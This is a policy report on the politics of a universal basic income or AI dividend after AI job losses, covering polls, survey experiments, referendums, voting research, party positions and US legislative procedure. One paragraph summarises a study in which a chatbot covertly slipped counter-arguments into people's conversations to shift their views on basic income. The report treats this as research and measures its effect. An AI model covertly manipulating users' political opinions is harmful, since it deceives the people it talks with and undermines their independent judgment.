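| Pew, 2020 | Every adult citizen, $1,000 a month | The federal government | 45% |
| Heartland and Rasmussen, 2025 | Every American | Technology companies | 62% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | All Americans | AI companies and data centres | 40% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | Recipients of a UBI | AI companies | 59% |
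| Just Capital, July 2026 | Everyone | AI companies | 65% |

Naming someone else as the payer probably explains much of the increase. We can't say exactly how many points it accounts for, because the polls are years apart and people have become more familiar with AI since the first. But the answers to Gallup's follow-up questions support this explanation. Among supporters of a UBI, 80% wanted companies to pay higher taxes for it, while 46% would pay more themselves. Only about 22% of all Americans therefore both wanted a UBI and would pay higher taxes for it.

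The Verasight figure is low because people tend to tick only a few boxes in a long list, and an empty box does not mean that they object. The AI dividend was still the most popular item, but its lead over free retraining (37%) and easier access to unemployment benefits (36%) is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 1,000.

Pollsters also leave out the size of the payment, or mention very different sums, though a voter could sensibly support one amount and oppose another. In June 2026, the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters and found support for a job guarantee or a UBI if AI does serious damage. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, asked afterward whether people had $15,000 or $50,000 in mind, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

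Question order also affects the answers. *What do Americans Think about Universal Basic Income?* (Freeland) found support and opposition about equal, but changing which questions came first could push the answers either way. In an American experiment reported in *Measuring and Framing Support for Universal Basic Income* (Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin, 2022), arguments against a UBI moved people more than arguments for it. If that holds in a real campaign, a 59% majority is more likely to shrink than to grow.

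Opinion on universal basic income (UBI) could change quickly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured the views of 3,160 people with three questions about UBI. One described it as enough money for basic shelter, healthcare and food, another specified $1,500 a month for all adult citizens, and the third didn't use the term. When a chatbot slipped arguments against people's views into ordinary conversations for eight weeks, opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. The study measured the larger effect immediately after the conversation, and some of it may fade. Even so, people with settled opinions don't usually move that far in one conversation.

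### Whether fear of automation creates demand

Survey experiments give little reason to expect demand for income support to surge as people learn more about the threat to jobs. In these experiments, researchers give information about the threat to a random part of the sample and compare its answers with everyone else's.

In three experiments reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang found that information about automation corrected people's beliefs about the threat to American jobs but did not raise support for policies that prepare workers for it. Beatrice Magistro and colleagues later told people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States about the costs and benefits of automation. This changed how fair people thought a firm's decision to automate was, but barely changed their policy preferences. In a non-experimental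 comparison of workers across Europe, Dermont and Weisstanner found that those in jobs at high risk of automation were no more supportive of a basic income than others.

Fear of losing one's own job may have a stronger effect than information about the economy. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column reposted by Naked Capitalism, describes an experiment run by the column's writers. Workers who became more afraid of automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Yet retraining comes near the top in the polls, which may be because people like it more as a policy for others than as a plan for themselves.

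An average can also hide opposite shifts in opinion. In a survey of people in the US and Germany by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), a majority saw automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Scientific information made people less concerned and shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs.

Worried voters may also ask for limits on technology instead of money. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people in Spain who were concerned about technology wanted the government to slow it down, but found little sign that they wanted more compensation. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) found that regulation had a similar appeal in 11 countries. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest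 when the scenario combined job losses with no extra profit for firms, and fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Its survey was conducted in spring 2024, before most people had much experience of AI at work.

Using AI seems to have a different effect from reading about it. In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people who had help from generative AI felt no more at risk than others and viewed the technology more positively, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. *Rage Against the Machine?* proposes that these participants were thinking about society as a whole rather than their own jobs.

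These experiments cannot reproduce a layoff, or a year in which several neighbours lose their jobs. People who have lost work may respond quite differently, and how they vote is separate evidence. But the experiments do make it doubtful that publicity about AI will build a majority for cash payments before job losses are visible. *The Argument*'s poll found that only 6% of voters counted AI among their two most important issues.

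### Two real votes

Voters have twice rejected basic income in prominent ballots. In June 2016, a Swiss proposal to put an unconditional basic income into the constitution won only 23.1% of the vote. It left the amount and the funding to later legislation, although campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults. As a result, opponents could estimate a very high cost for a proposal that supporters had to defend as a principle. The Swiss government recommended a "no", and every canton voted against it.

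In October 2025, Hamburg voted on a much smaller proposal, a three-year trial that would have paid a basic income to about 2,000 residents at a cost of about €50 million. About 37% voted for it. On the same day, a majority approved stricter climate targets for the city, so voters were not rejecting every proposal on the ballot.

Neither vote matched the situation that the recent American polls describe. Unemployment was low in Switzerland, and neither proposal came with a tax on AI companies. People who are unsure also tend to vote for the status quo in a referendum, whereas they can support a change in a poll without consequences. Still, Hamburg's voters rejected a trial that would have cost a tiny fraction of a full programme, which is discouraging for advocates who want to begin with a trial because it seems harmless.

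### Whether cash can replace work

Opponents of a UBI often argue that a job gives people things that money can't. AEI's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn’t Gotten the Memo* makes the conservative case and dismisses promises of abundance from AI as no better founded than fears of mass unemployment. On the left, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative also rejected basic income as the way to deal with AI's economic effects, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*.

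Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) includes nearly 1,000 written answers on how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI does more of the work. The most common theme was work that needs human contact, such as nursing and teaching. Many Republicans recommended learning a trade, and Democrats mentioned a universal basic income about seven times as often as Republicans did.

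There is good evidence that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health by more than the loss of pay can explain, and the harm grows the longer it lasts. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence along with research on other groups of people without ordinary jobs. It also reports that most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins.

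Supporters of unconditional payments reply that much of the harm of being out of work comes from the stigma and from having no choice. Retirees generally report high wellbeing if they left work voluntarily. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even though their income and daily routine stay the same, presumably because nobody expects them to have a job any more. Supporters argue that an unconditional payment would let more people choose whether to work, and would support activities that official targets overlook. Lee (2026), in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, asks whether taking part in society means more than "employment, education and training", the categories in a British review of youth benefits.

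A large survey provides some support for this reply. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the US, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. Most said they would leave for their full salary, and many for less. The median was 70% of salary among those who work mainly for the money, and 80% among those who value the work for its own sake. But a fifth of workers said they would stay even if offered 120%, and that share was much the same at every income level. These answers are hypothetical, and the behaviour of lottery winners suggests that fewer people would quit than say they would.

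These percentages are also far above what most UBI plans would pay. A UBI of $1,000 a month is too little to make leaving work a real choice for someone on a mid-level wage. Someone whose employer has replaced them with software did not choose to leave. The reply is therefore more convincing for a rich society with generous payments than for the first years of an American programme.

Guaranteed jobs have a similar problem, because a job that the government invents to keep people busy may not give them a sense of purpose. In the Gulf states, where governments have long employed many of their citizens on good pay, state jobs have sustained high wellbeing, but Chan and colleagues note that these jobs can also create dependence and make people unwilling to take ordinary work. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to choose between a society of guaranteed jobs and one of guaranteed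 income, they preferred jobs by 52% to 39% overall and by 47% to 41% in North America. But the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions, and only 27% of the same people thought their present job met their own definition of a good one.

Some of the preference for jobs may come from distrust of the alternative rather than from the meaning people find in work. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher whom Perrigo (2026) quotes in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, thinks people are more confident of getting ahead through work than of receiving a good and stable income from the AI economy. If she is right, people would object less to a payment that had arrived reliably for several years, but a government introducing one would not yet have that record. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary after a large AI shock but would not make up for everything that workers lose, and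 Chan and colleagues reach much the same view. On this evidence, a government that can provide only cash or jobs quickly should begin with cash, because people need money for rent more urgently than they need a sense of purpose.

### What each version gives up

A programme of training and new public jobs is the safest choice with voters, but it may be the least useful in a severe shock. Ramamurti points out that retraining for Americans who lost jobs to trade has a poor record, and that retraining is even less likely to work if there are fewer jobs to train for. Public jobs avoid that problem, but someone has to organise the work before anyone can be paid for it.

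Expanding unemployment insurance is nearly as popular as retraining and would use an existing system, but it would leave some people out. Current earnings and work-experience rules exclude new graduates, though the Verasight option that polled about as well as retraining would have dropped those rules. Even that version would miss people who keep their jobs at lower pay, a gap that the basic income campaigner Scott Santens raised in response to the Data for Progress poll.

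A fund only for workers displaced by AI sounds fairer to many people. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported such a fund, paid for by large companies that replace workers with AI. Someone would have to decide whether AI caused each applicant's unemployment, which would be almost impossible to determine for graduates who were never hired.

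An AI dividend covers everyone and avoids the complaint about paying people not to work. TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* reports that 69% of Americans support moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and 64% did when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor. A dividend also fits the most common reason for sharing AI's wealth in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, which was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. This reason was given by 46%, compared with 32% who saw the money as compensation for lost jobs. But the size of the dividend is uncertain, and $100 a month would not cover rent.

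A UBI large enough to live on would reach the most people, but its majority support is the weakest. Even if AI companies paid for it, opponents could erase its lead in the Data for Progress poll by winning over about one voter in ten, and they might do so by persuading people that their own taxes would rise. A wider unemployment benefit alongside a small dividend looks like a better first bill. A dismissed programmer would get most of the help, an unemployed graduate would get some, and supporters of a full UBI would get a payment to every citizen that a later government could increase.

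## How job loss moves votes, and where parties stand

Over the past thirty years, places that lost work to robots or imports have mostly moved towards the nationalist right, which rarely campaigns for more generous benefits. If AI has the same effect, job losses could rise for years without producing a majority for an income guarantee.

### Why people who lose work may not vote for redistribution

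The simplest theory is that displaced workers vote according to their finances. People who lose income have more to gain from benefits and less to lose from taxes, so they should move towards parties that promise redistribution. Their opinions do seem to move that way. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) cites two earlier studies in which workers at greater risk from automation wanted the government to do more about inequality.

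People who hold that opinion may not vote on it. They have to believe that a party would keep its promise, which became harder after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments had less to spend. In much of Europe the mainstream left and right had also moved closer together on welfare, which gave voters less choice. Trade unions used to link factory workers to left-wing parties, but automation reduces the number of workers unions can reach. Stanig told PsyPost he suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why the reaction to automation took a right-wing form, but he was still collecting the data to test this.

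Displaced workers may also blame immigrants rather than automation for the loss of their jobs. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants proposed laying off more immigrant workers when automation was the reason for the layoffs than when the reason was a general restructuring. A worker who blames immigrants will see a party's promise to restrict immigration as a remedy, even if it would not bring the job back.

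Others take less part in politics. Across 23 European countries between 2002 and 2018, people exposed to automation were about 10% less likely to be politically active, although the gap was smaller among better-off people and where unions were strong.

Jacobs adds that a job gives people status as well as pay, so workers who lose one can receive benefits and still feel pushed aside. He cites research finding that welfare payments did not stop displaced workers from moving towards populist parties. If he is right, an income guarantee could help people pay their rent but win its sponsors few votes.

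### Robots, imports and elections

The main studies compare places, or groups of people, that faced different numbers of robots or imports. For robots, a common measure of an area's exposure is

E = Σ sᵢ × Δrᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of the area's workers in industry i, and Δrᵢ is the number of robots that the industry added nationally per thousand workers. Suppose a fifth of an area's workers made cars, and carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers while other industries added none. The area's exposure would be 0.2 × 10 = 2.

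A local slump could lead firms to automate and also turn voters against the government, so automation and votes would be correlated even if robots had no effect on votes. Researchers therefore estimate an area's exposure to robots from things that local events could not have caused, such as the pace of robot adoption in other countries or the industries the area had decades earlier.

Anelli and colleagues studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Greater exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties, both in district results and among individual voters. Left-wing parties gained nothing, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. People more exposed to robots were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

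*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) bases its measure of individual exposure on the jobs that someone would probably have held before robots were adopted. The measure therefore covers a young man who would once have worked in a car factory and now serves fast food, even though he never lost a job to a robot. This makes it unusually relevant to AI, because the American graduates whom firms have not hired since 2022 are in much the same position. According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, moving from low to high exposure raised support for the radical right by 3.5 percentage points, a large effect given that average support was only about 5%.

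Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, examined the 2016 US presidential election across 3,108 counties. In their preferred estimate, each extra unit of exposure between 2011 and 2015 raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.3 percentage points between 2012 and 2016. An ordinary regression with the same controls gives only 0.5 points. Donald Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign, but he promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which had been automated.

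The evidence on trade covers a longer period. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) followed the areas that faced the most competition from Chinese imports after 2000. Support for the Republican presidential candidate rose there, and campaign donations shifted from moderates to both the left and the right. In House elections, mostly white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while areas where white residents were a minority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost the most in both kinds of area. The hardest-hit areas also drew more in government benefits, but this did not prevent the shift.

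The table compares places or people at the 75th percentile of exposure with those at the 25th. The figure for Frey and colleagues is their preferred estimate (1.309) multiplied by the gap in exposure between counties at those percentiles (0.66). The figure for presidential elections comes from a similar calculation.

| Study | Cause | Outcome | Effect of higher exposure, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
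| Anelli and colleagues | Robots in Western Europe | Support for the radical right | +3.5 |
| Frey and colleagues | Robots in the US | Republican presidential vote, 2012 to 2016 | +0.9 |
| Autor and colleagues | Chinese imports to the US | Republican presidential vote, 2000 to 2016 | +1.0 |
| Autor and colleagues | Chinese imports to the US | Chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House, 2002 to 2016 | +13.2 |

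The last figure is much larger because it measures seats rather than votes. Republicans gained votes mainly in competitive districts, where a small shift can change the winner, while Democrats gained them in districts that were not close. The seat estimate is also imprecise, and both trade estimates fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had grown by 95% less. Autor and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a China shock half as large. Both can be right, because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many small changes could have reversed the result. But both calculations assume that robots or imports changed votes only in the places they affected directly, which makes the comparisons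 between places more reliable than the claims about who would have won.

Automation does not always reduce the total number of jobs in a region. *How Technological Change Affects Regional Electorates* describes parts of West Germany where growth in services and skilled office work more than made up for lost factory jobs. The new jobs also changed who lived and voted there.

A more basic limitation is that voters can only choose among the parties on the ballot, and hardly any of these elections had a major party offering a large new income guarantee. Italy's March 2018 election did, but it came too late for these studies. The Five Star Movement, a populist party that called itself neither left nor right, promised a "citizens' income" for people on low incomes. It came first with about a third of the vote and did best in the south, where unemployment was highest. It then governed with the League,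 a radical-right party, and the first payments went out in April 2019, just over a year after the election. Anger about lost work can therefore lead to a cash programme, but probably only if someone is already campaigning for one.

### Whether office workers would behave differently

AI threatens different people than robots did. The think tank Brookings found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and that these 62 held three-quarters of the 100 counties' population. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to work in exposed occupations and to use AI at work: 27.8% of Democrats used it at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. These are correlations and cannot show that AI has changed anyone's vote. No election has yet followed AI job losses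 large enough to provide the kind of evidence that exists for robots.

Office workers may demand compensation more forcefully than factory workers, because they vote more, donate more and know more people with influence. In Britain between 1997 and 2013, the spread of digital technology raised turnout among highly skilled workers and lowered it among people with little education. People with degrees and high incomes usually prefer spending on education to more generous benefits, but they become more supportive of compensation once they think their own jobs are at risk. Many of them already vote for the party more likely to provide it.

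However, many live where Democrats win easily. A laid-off programmer in San Francisco who becomes a passionate supporter of basic income only adds a vote to a safe majority, much as Democrats gained votes but no seats from the China shock in safe districts. Such voters would have more influence in primaries, which effectively decide safe seats, and through donations, which can go to candidates anywhere.

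They might not stay on the left. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, raises the possibility that graduates who feel replaceable will turn to right-wing populists, as less educated workers did. Jacobs found that white-collar and blue-collar workers have similar motives for working, so office workers are about as likely to miss more than the pay when they lose a job. Workers who value their work for its purpose, its status or their colleagues reacted most sharply when they expected AI to harm their industry, and became more likely to see the political system as "rigged". Those who work mainly for the money were the most supportive of redistribution, but also the most eager to tear down existing political institutions.

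A UBI of $1,000 a month might not appeal much to someone who used to earn $8,000. Lawyers and accountants could instead ask for rules that reserve certain tasks for licensed professionals, which would protect their salaries but do nothing for people outside the profession. The effects so far are clearest among recent graduates in exposed occupations, who belong to the age group that votes least. On balance, white-collar job loss would probably push Democrats towards an income guarantee sooner than factory closures did, but it is less likely to win them new seats.

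### The Democrats after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The most striking result for supporters of an income guarantee came from Texas, where James Talarico had centred his economic platform on an AI dividend. He told a crowd of about 1,300 in Arlington that AI companies use the public's "collective intellectual property" and that "we want our royalty checks" (Knight 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). Under his plan, every citizen would own a piece of the companies. He also proposed a higher minimum wage, universal child care and a permanent, larger Child Tax Credit.

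James Talarico won the Texas Senate race (Schneider 2026, *Democrat James Talarico wins Texas Senate seat*), ending a three-decade losing streak for Texas Democrats. His victory is weak evidence that voters want an AI dividend. He ran a campaign built on civility against Ken Paxton, a Republican with a long record of scandals (Drusch and Fitzgerald 2026, *Talarico pulls off the unthinkable, breaking Texas Democrats’ three-decade losing streak*), and it was an excellent year for Democrats everywhere. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Talarico's win does show that a candidate can campaign prominently on an AI dividend in a conservative state and still win.

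Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has gone further on ownership, proposing to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, far more than even Anthropic's extreme scenario implies. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. A long halt would conflict with his plan for a public fund because it would reduce the profits on which the fund's stake depends.

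Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts prefers guaranteed work, and in 2021 she first introduced a resolution calling for a federal job guarantee. Such a resolution states a goal but doesn't create a programme. Other Democrats have written bills, including one from Senator Ron Wyden that would start payments automatically and one from Representative Greg Casar that would tax the use of AI. The party hasn't chosen between cash, jobs and shares for people who lose work.

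### Republicans between populism and work

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Sanders had argued for something similar. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Trump told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He was responding partly to his own supporters. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, had attacked AI companies in many podcast episodes for destroying jobs and concentrating power.

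A government can own a stake in a company without paying citizens an income from it. The Trump administration took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and promised citizens no payment from it. But Trump likes the idea of sending people cheques. In November 2025 he proposed a $2,000 "dividend" from tariff revenue, so a Trump-branded AI dividend is easier to imagine than a UBI.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has concentrated on layoffs. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report the jobs they cut because of AI. The reports would help legislators agree on how many jobs AI has eliminated, and without that they are unlikely to agree on a remedy. But the bill would not count jobs that firms never advertised, and it would not provide income to people who lose their jobs. Lichtenberg reported that Republican lawmakers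 repeatedly tried to restrict the industry over job losses and child safety, and that the White House rebuffed them each time.

Most Republican policy is still based on the assumption that adults should work for their income. The party's July 2025 tax and spending law extended work requirements for food aid and introduced them in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. As labour secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer promoted apprenticeships and training in AI skills. Conservative writers have made the case for work at AEI and in *National Review*, where Oren Cass argued in 2016 that a basic income would make work optional and turn the government into the main provider for families. In June 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, dismissed the idea of people living on government benefits after AI as a fantasy of the left and said it would not happen.

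Opposition to paying people who could work is older than AI and does not depend on forecasts about it. Evidence of mass unemployment might weaken that opposition, because requiring people to look for work makes little sense when there are few jobs. Until then, a Republican who wants to vote for an AI dividend will probably describe it as a return on property, as Alaska's Republicans have long described the yearly payment from the state's oil fund.

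### What the AI companies have offered

AI companies talk about income support more readily than most politicians, but they have made few firm commitments. In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large companies pay part of their value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adults. He later suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power to use or sell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a tax on AI revenue in 2025. That October, the company published a list of possible policies ranging from training grants to new taxes and public investment funds, depending on how severe the disruption became.

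Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", with AI and robots making goods so plentiful that everyone can live well without having to work. Even if he is right, a worker who loses a job in 2028 needs money before that abundance arrives. Musk also led the Trump administration's drive to cut federal spending and staff in 2025, which makes him an awkward ally for anyone trying to build a large public programme.

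The companies have a financial reason to support some kind of compensation, because without it voters might demand that the companies slow down. They also have a reason to prefer that taxpayers in general pay for it. Their proposals are easiest to believe when they name a tax that the companies themselves would owe, as Amodei's did.

### Governing parties in other democracies

Politicians elsewhere say even less about income support. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to classify the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were about investing in AI and helping firms adopt it, 21.8% were about regulation or restriction, and 20.6% were about training. Compensation made up 2.3%, even though the category included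 unemployment insurance and shorter working hours as well as basic income.

The parties disagreed mainly over whether AI was a threat. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, while 80–86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned both about equally. Governing parties of every kind were more enthusiastic about AI than the opposition.

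The radical right won the votes of many workers who lost out to robots, but surprisingly it has not tried to do the same with AI, and its speeches resemble those of ordinary conservatives. Its position could change quickly if job losses became visible. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare partly because too few people have lost work to AI to form a constituency. Their count leaves out upper chambers, so it misses Sanders and Hawley, and it ended before Trump's remarks in June.

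Britain's Labour government fits the general pattern. In January 2026 it promised free AI training for up to 10 million workers by 2030. That month its investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said some form of basic income might be needed to help workers in industries displaced by AI, but the government did not adopt the idea. Labour has the majority to pass an income guarantee quickly, so any delay would come mostly from deciding to do it.

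The governing party in South Korea, whose parliament is not among the 33, is much more open to cash payments. President Lee Jae-myung campaigned for basic income for years before he took office in June 2025. Parliament passed his first extra budget on 4 July, and payments of at least 150,000 won (about $110) to every citizen began on 21 July to revive consumer spending. His government has also started to pay residents of some shrinking rural counties 150,000 won a month for two years. Before his election, Lee suggested that if Korea produced a company like Nvidia, the public could own 30% of it and rely less on taxes. Conservatives accused him of socialism, but he won the election. These programmes are small and none is a response to AI, but they show that a governing party with a long-standing interest in basic income can get money to people within weeks of an election.

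### Whether there is still no workable policy

Early in Trump's second term, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that politicians were eager to act on AI job losses but had nothing suitable to propose. His test in *AI & Jobs* was whether a mainstream legislator would feel good about introducing an idea as a bill the next day, and he thought no existing proposal passed.

Leicht objects to a UBI partly because opponents would persuade voters that they would pay more than they received. He also argues that people living on a government payment would have no threat comparable to withholding their labour if the government decided to stop it. He rejects universal basic compute because hardly anyone wants computing power in place of a wage. He also rejects rules against adopting AI, because competitors elsewhere would overtake any economy that had them. He likes the idea of steering AI towards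 helping workers instead of replacing them, but doubts that governments can do it, because companies expect to earn more from AI that works independently.

Part of Leicht's argument is now out of date. He wrote that the political climate was very far from redistribution, but since then a Republican president has talked about taking shares in AI companies, and a Democrat has won in Texas on a promise of dividends. Legislators have also introduced bills on automatic payments, AI taxes and layoff reporting. An AI dividend also partly answers his point about power, because people tend to defend something they own more fiercely than a benefit, though a later Congress could still take it away.

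Leicht was more accurate about the quality of the ideas, since popular measures such as training and a dividend may still do too little in a severe shock. He suggested combining proposals, as Talarico's platform does by including child care and tax credits alongside the dividend.

Leicht probably overestimated the political energy, which he expected to be too strong to fade. Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, and it did not decide the midterms. In late 2026 there are more workable bills than he predicted and less pressure to pass them. No group of legislators large enough to enact a bill agrees on which one it should be.

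### Three possible coalitions

The left could try to act alone. A Democratic majority in both houses would probably combine wider unemployment insurance with a dividend and a larger Child Tax Credit, which together would reach dismissed workers, unemployed graduates and low-paid parents. The left is the only coalition whose members want an income guarantee for its own sake. But Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and if Anthropic's extreme scenario began at once, about 7 million more Americans would be out of work by then. Democrats could also split over jobs versus cash, and those from conservative states have particular reason to avoid a vote on paying people who don't work.

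Populists from both parties could join forces against the AI companies. Sanders, Hawley and Bannon agree on little except that a few firms are gaining too much at workers' expense, but Trump's interest in public stakes gives them an opening that no Democratic bill has. They might agree on a public fund, compulsory reports on layoffs and some limits on replacing workers. Italy's Five Star Movement and League made a similar deal in 2019, though their government collapsed after 14 months in office. Each party got the programme it cared about most, a citizens' income for Five Star and earlier retirement for the League.

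An American version would be just as fragile. Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies, while many populist Republicans would object to sending money to people who could work, and even more to sending it to immigrants. The White House has already stopped Republican bills that the industry disliked. In most other democracies, such a coalition is not yet possible because the radical right still welcomes AI.

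The third option is a deal between the AI industry and moderates in both parties. It would probably provide training, wage insurance and perhaps longer unemployment benefits in exchange for lighter or more predictable regulation. This deal could pass soonest because it would require little from anyone, but it would do little for graduates who have never had a job. It would become harder to sustain as soon as the companies had to pay a noticeable share of the cost, or if layoffs rose so fast that offering training seemed insulting. Many voters would distrust any safety net that the AI companies had helped to design.

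An AI dividend is the only form of support with at least some sympathy in all three camps. Talarico campaigned on it, Trump has talked about the company stakes that could fund it, and Altman proposed a version of it in 2021. Their funds would be very different, though. Before anyone could receive a cheque, Congress would have to decide how much of each company the public should own, and whether the profits should go to citizens or to the Treasury.

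## Getting an income guarantee through the legislature

A bill agreed on by one of these coalitions would face five veto points, which are stages at which a person or body can stop a law: the committees, the House floor, the Senate filibuster, the president and the courts. Congress could override a presidential veto. From January 2027 Democrats will control the committees and the House, but they will be four votes short of ending a filibuster, and Donald Trump will be president for two more years.

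### Five places where a bill can fail

A bill that raises taxes or pays benefits normally goes to the Ways and Means Committee in the House and the Finance Committee in the Senate, where the chair decides whether the committee votes on it. Members have introduced about 17,500 bills in the 119th Congress, which sits from January 2025 to January 2027, and 87.3% never left committee, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). Only 71 failed in a floor vote. Committees kill serious proposals less often than the 87.3% suggests, because members write many bills to make a point and leaders often fold the text of one bill into another. Still, most bills fail because nobody schedules a vote, so no legislator has to explain opposing them.

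A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, which is 218 votes if every member votes. The majority party's leaders choose which bills come up for a vote, although 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition.

The Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on most bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) traces the lack of such a rule to a change in 1806. Senators once had to keep talking to delay a bill. Today a senator can simply object, and the majority then needs 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill. Even with 60 votes, the majority can lose several days to the procedure.

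The president can sign a bill, veto it or do nothing. If he does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law as long as Congress is in session. A housing bill became law this way in July 2026, after Trump refused to sign it in protest at the Senate's failure to act on an elections bill (CBS News, *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it*, 2026).

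Courts can rule on an income guarantee only after it is enacted. In May 1937 the Supreme Court upheld unemployment insurance by 5 votes to 4 and Social Security pensions by 7 to 2, so federal cash payments have a strong legal basis. Programmes that depend on the states are less secure. In 2012 the Court allowed states to refuse an expansion of Medicaid, and several still do. An AI dividend might be the hardest to defend in court, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and AI companies could argue that a compulsory transfer of half their stock is a taking. Even if the government won, a lawsuit could delay the first payment.

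### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation is the main way around the filibuster. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, which senators cannot filibuster and which doesn't go to the president. The resolution instructs committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The committees write their parts, and the budget committees combine these into one bill. The Senate debates the bill for no more than 20 hours, then votes on amendments and finally on the bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass. A party can usually do this only once or twice a year.

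Congress passed four of the largest tax and benefit laws of the past decade in this way.

| Law | Main contents | Senate vote | Days from introduction to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law of 2017 | Lower income and company taxes, larger child credit | 51–48 | 50 |
| American Rescue Plan, 2021 | $1,400 cheques, monthly child payments, longer unemployment benefits | 50–49 | 15 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Energy tax credits, health subsidies | 51–50 | 323 |
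| Tax and spending law of 2025 | Extended tax cuts, less Medicaid and food aid | 51–50 | 45 |

No senator from the minority party voted for any of these bills, so both parties relied on a procedure that needs no minority votes. The last column leaves out the weeks spent on each budget resolution. President Biden announced the American Rescue Plan eight weeks before he signed it.

The main limit on reconciliation is the Byrd rule, which Congress adopted in the 1980s at the urging of Senator Robert Byrd. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or changes them only as a side effect. The rule also excludes changes to Social Security pensions and anything that would add to the deficit after the period the budget resolution covers, usually ten years. The Senate needs 60 votes to override a valid objection.

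Cash payments fit these rules well. Congress could write a UBI or a negative income tax as a refundable tax credit, which pays people even if they owe no tax. A job guarantee fits less well, because Congress could fund the jobs but rules about wages and hours might not qualify. In February 2021, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that a $15 minimum wage didn't qualify. For an AI dividend, a tax on AI companies and a payment to citizens would probably qualify, but instructions on how a public fund should vote its shares probably would not. The Hawley–Warner bill on reporting layoffs has almost no effect on the budget, so it would need 60 votes.

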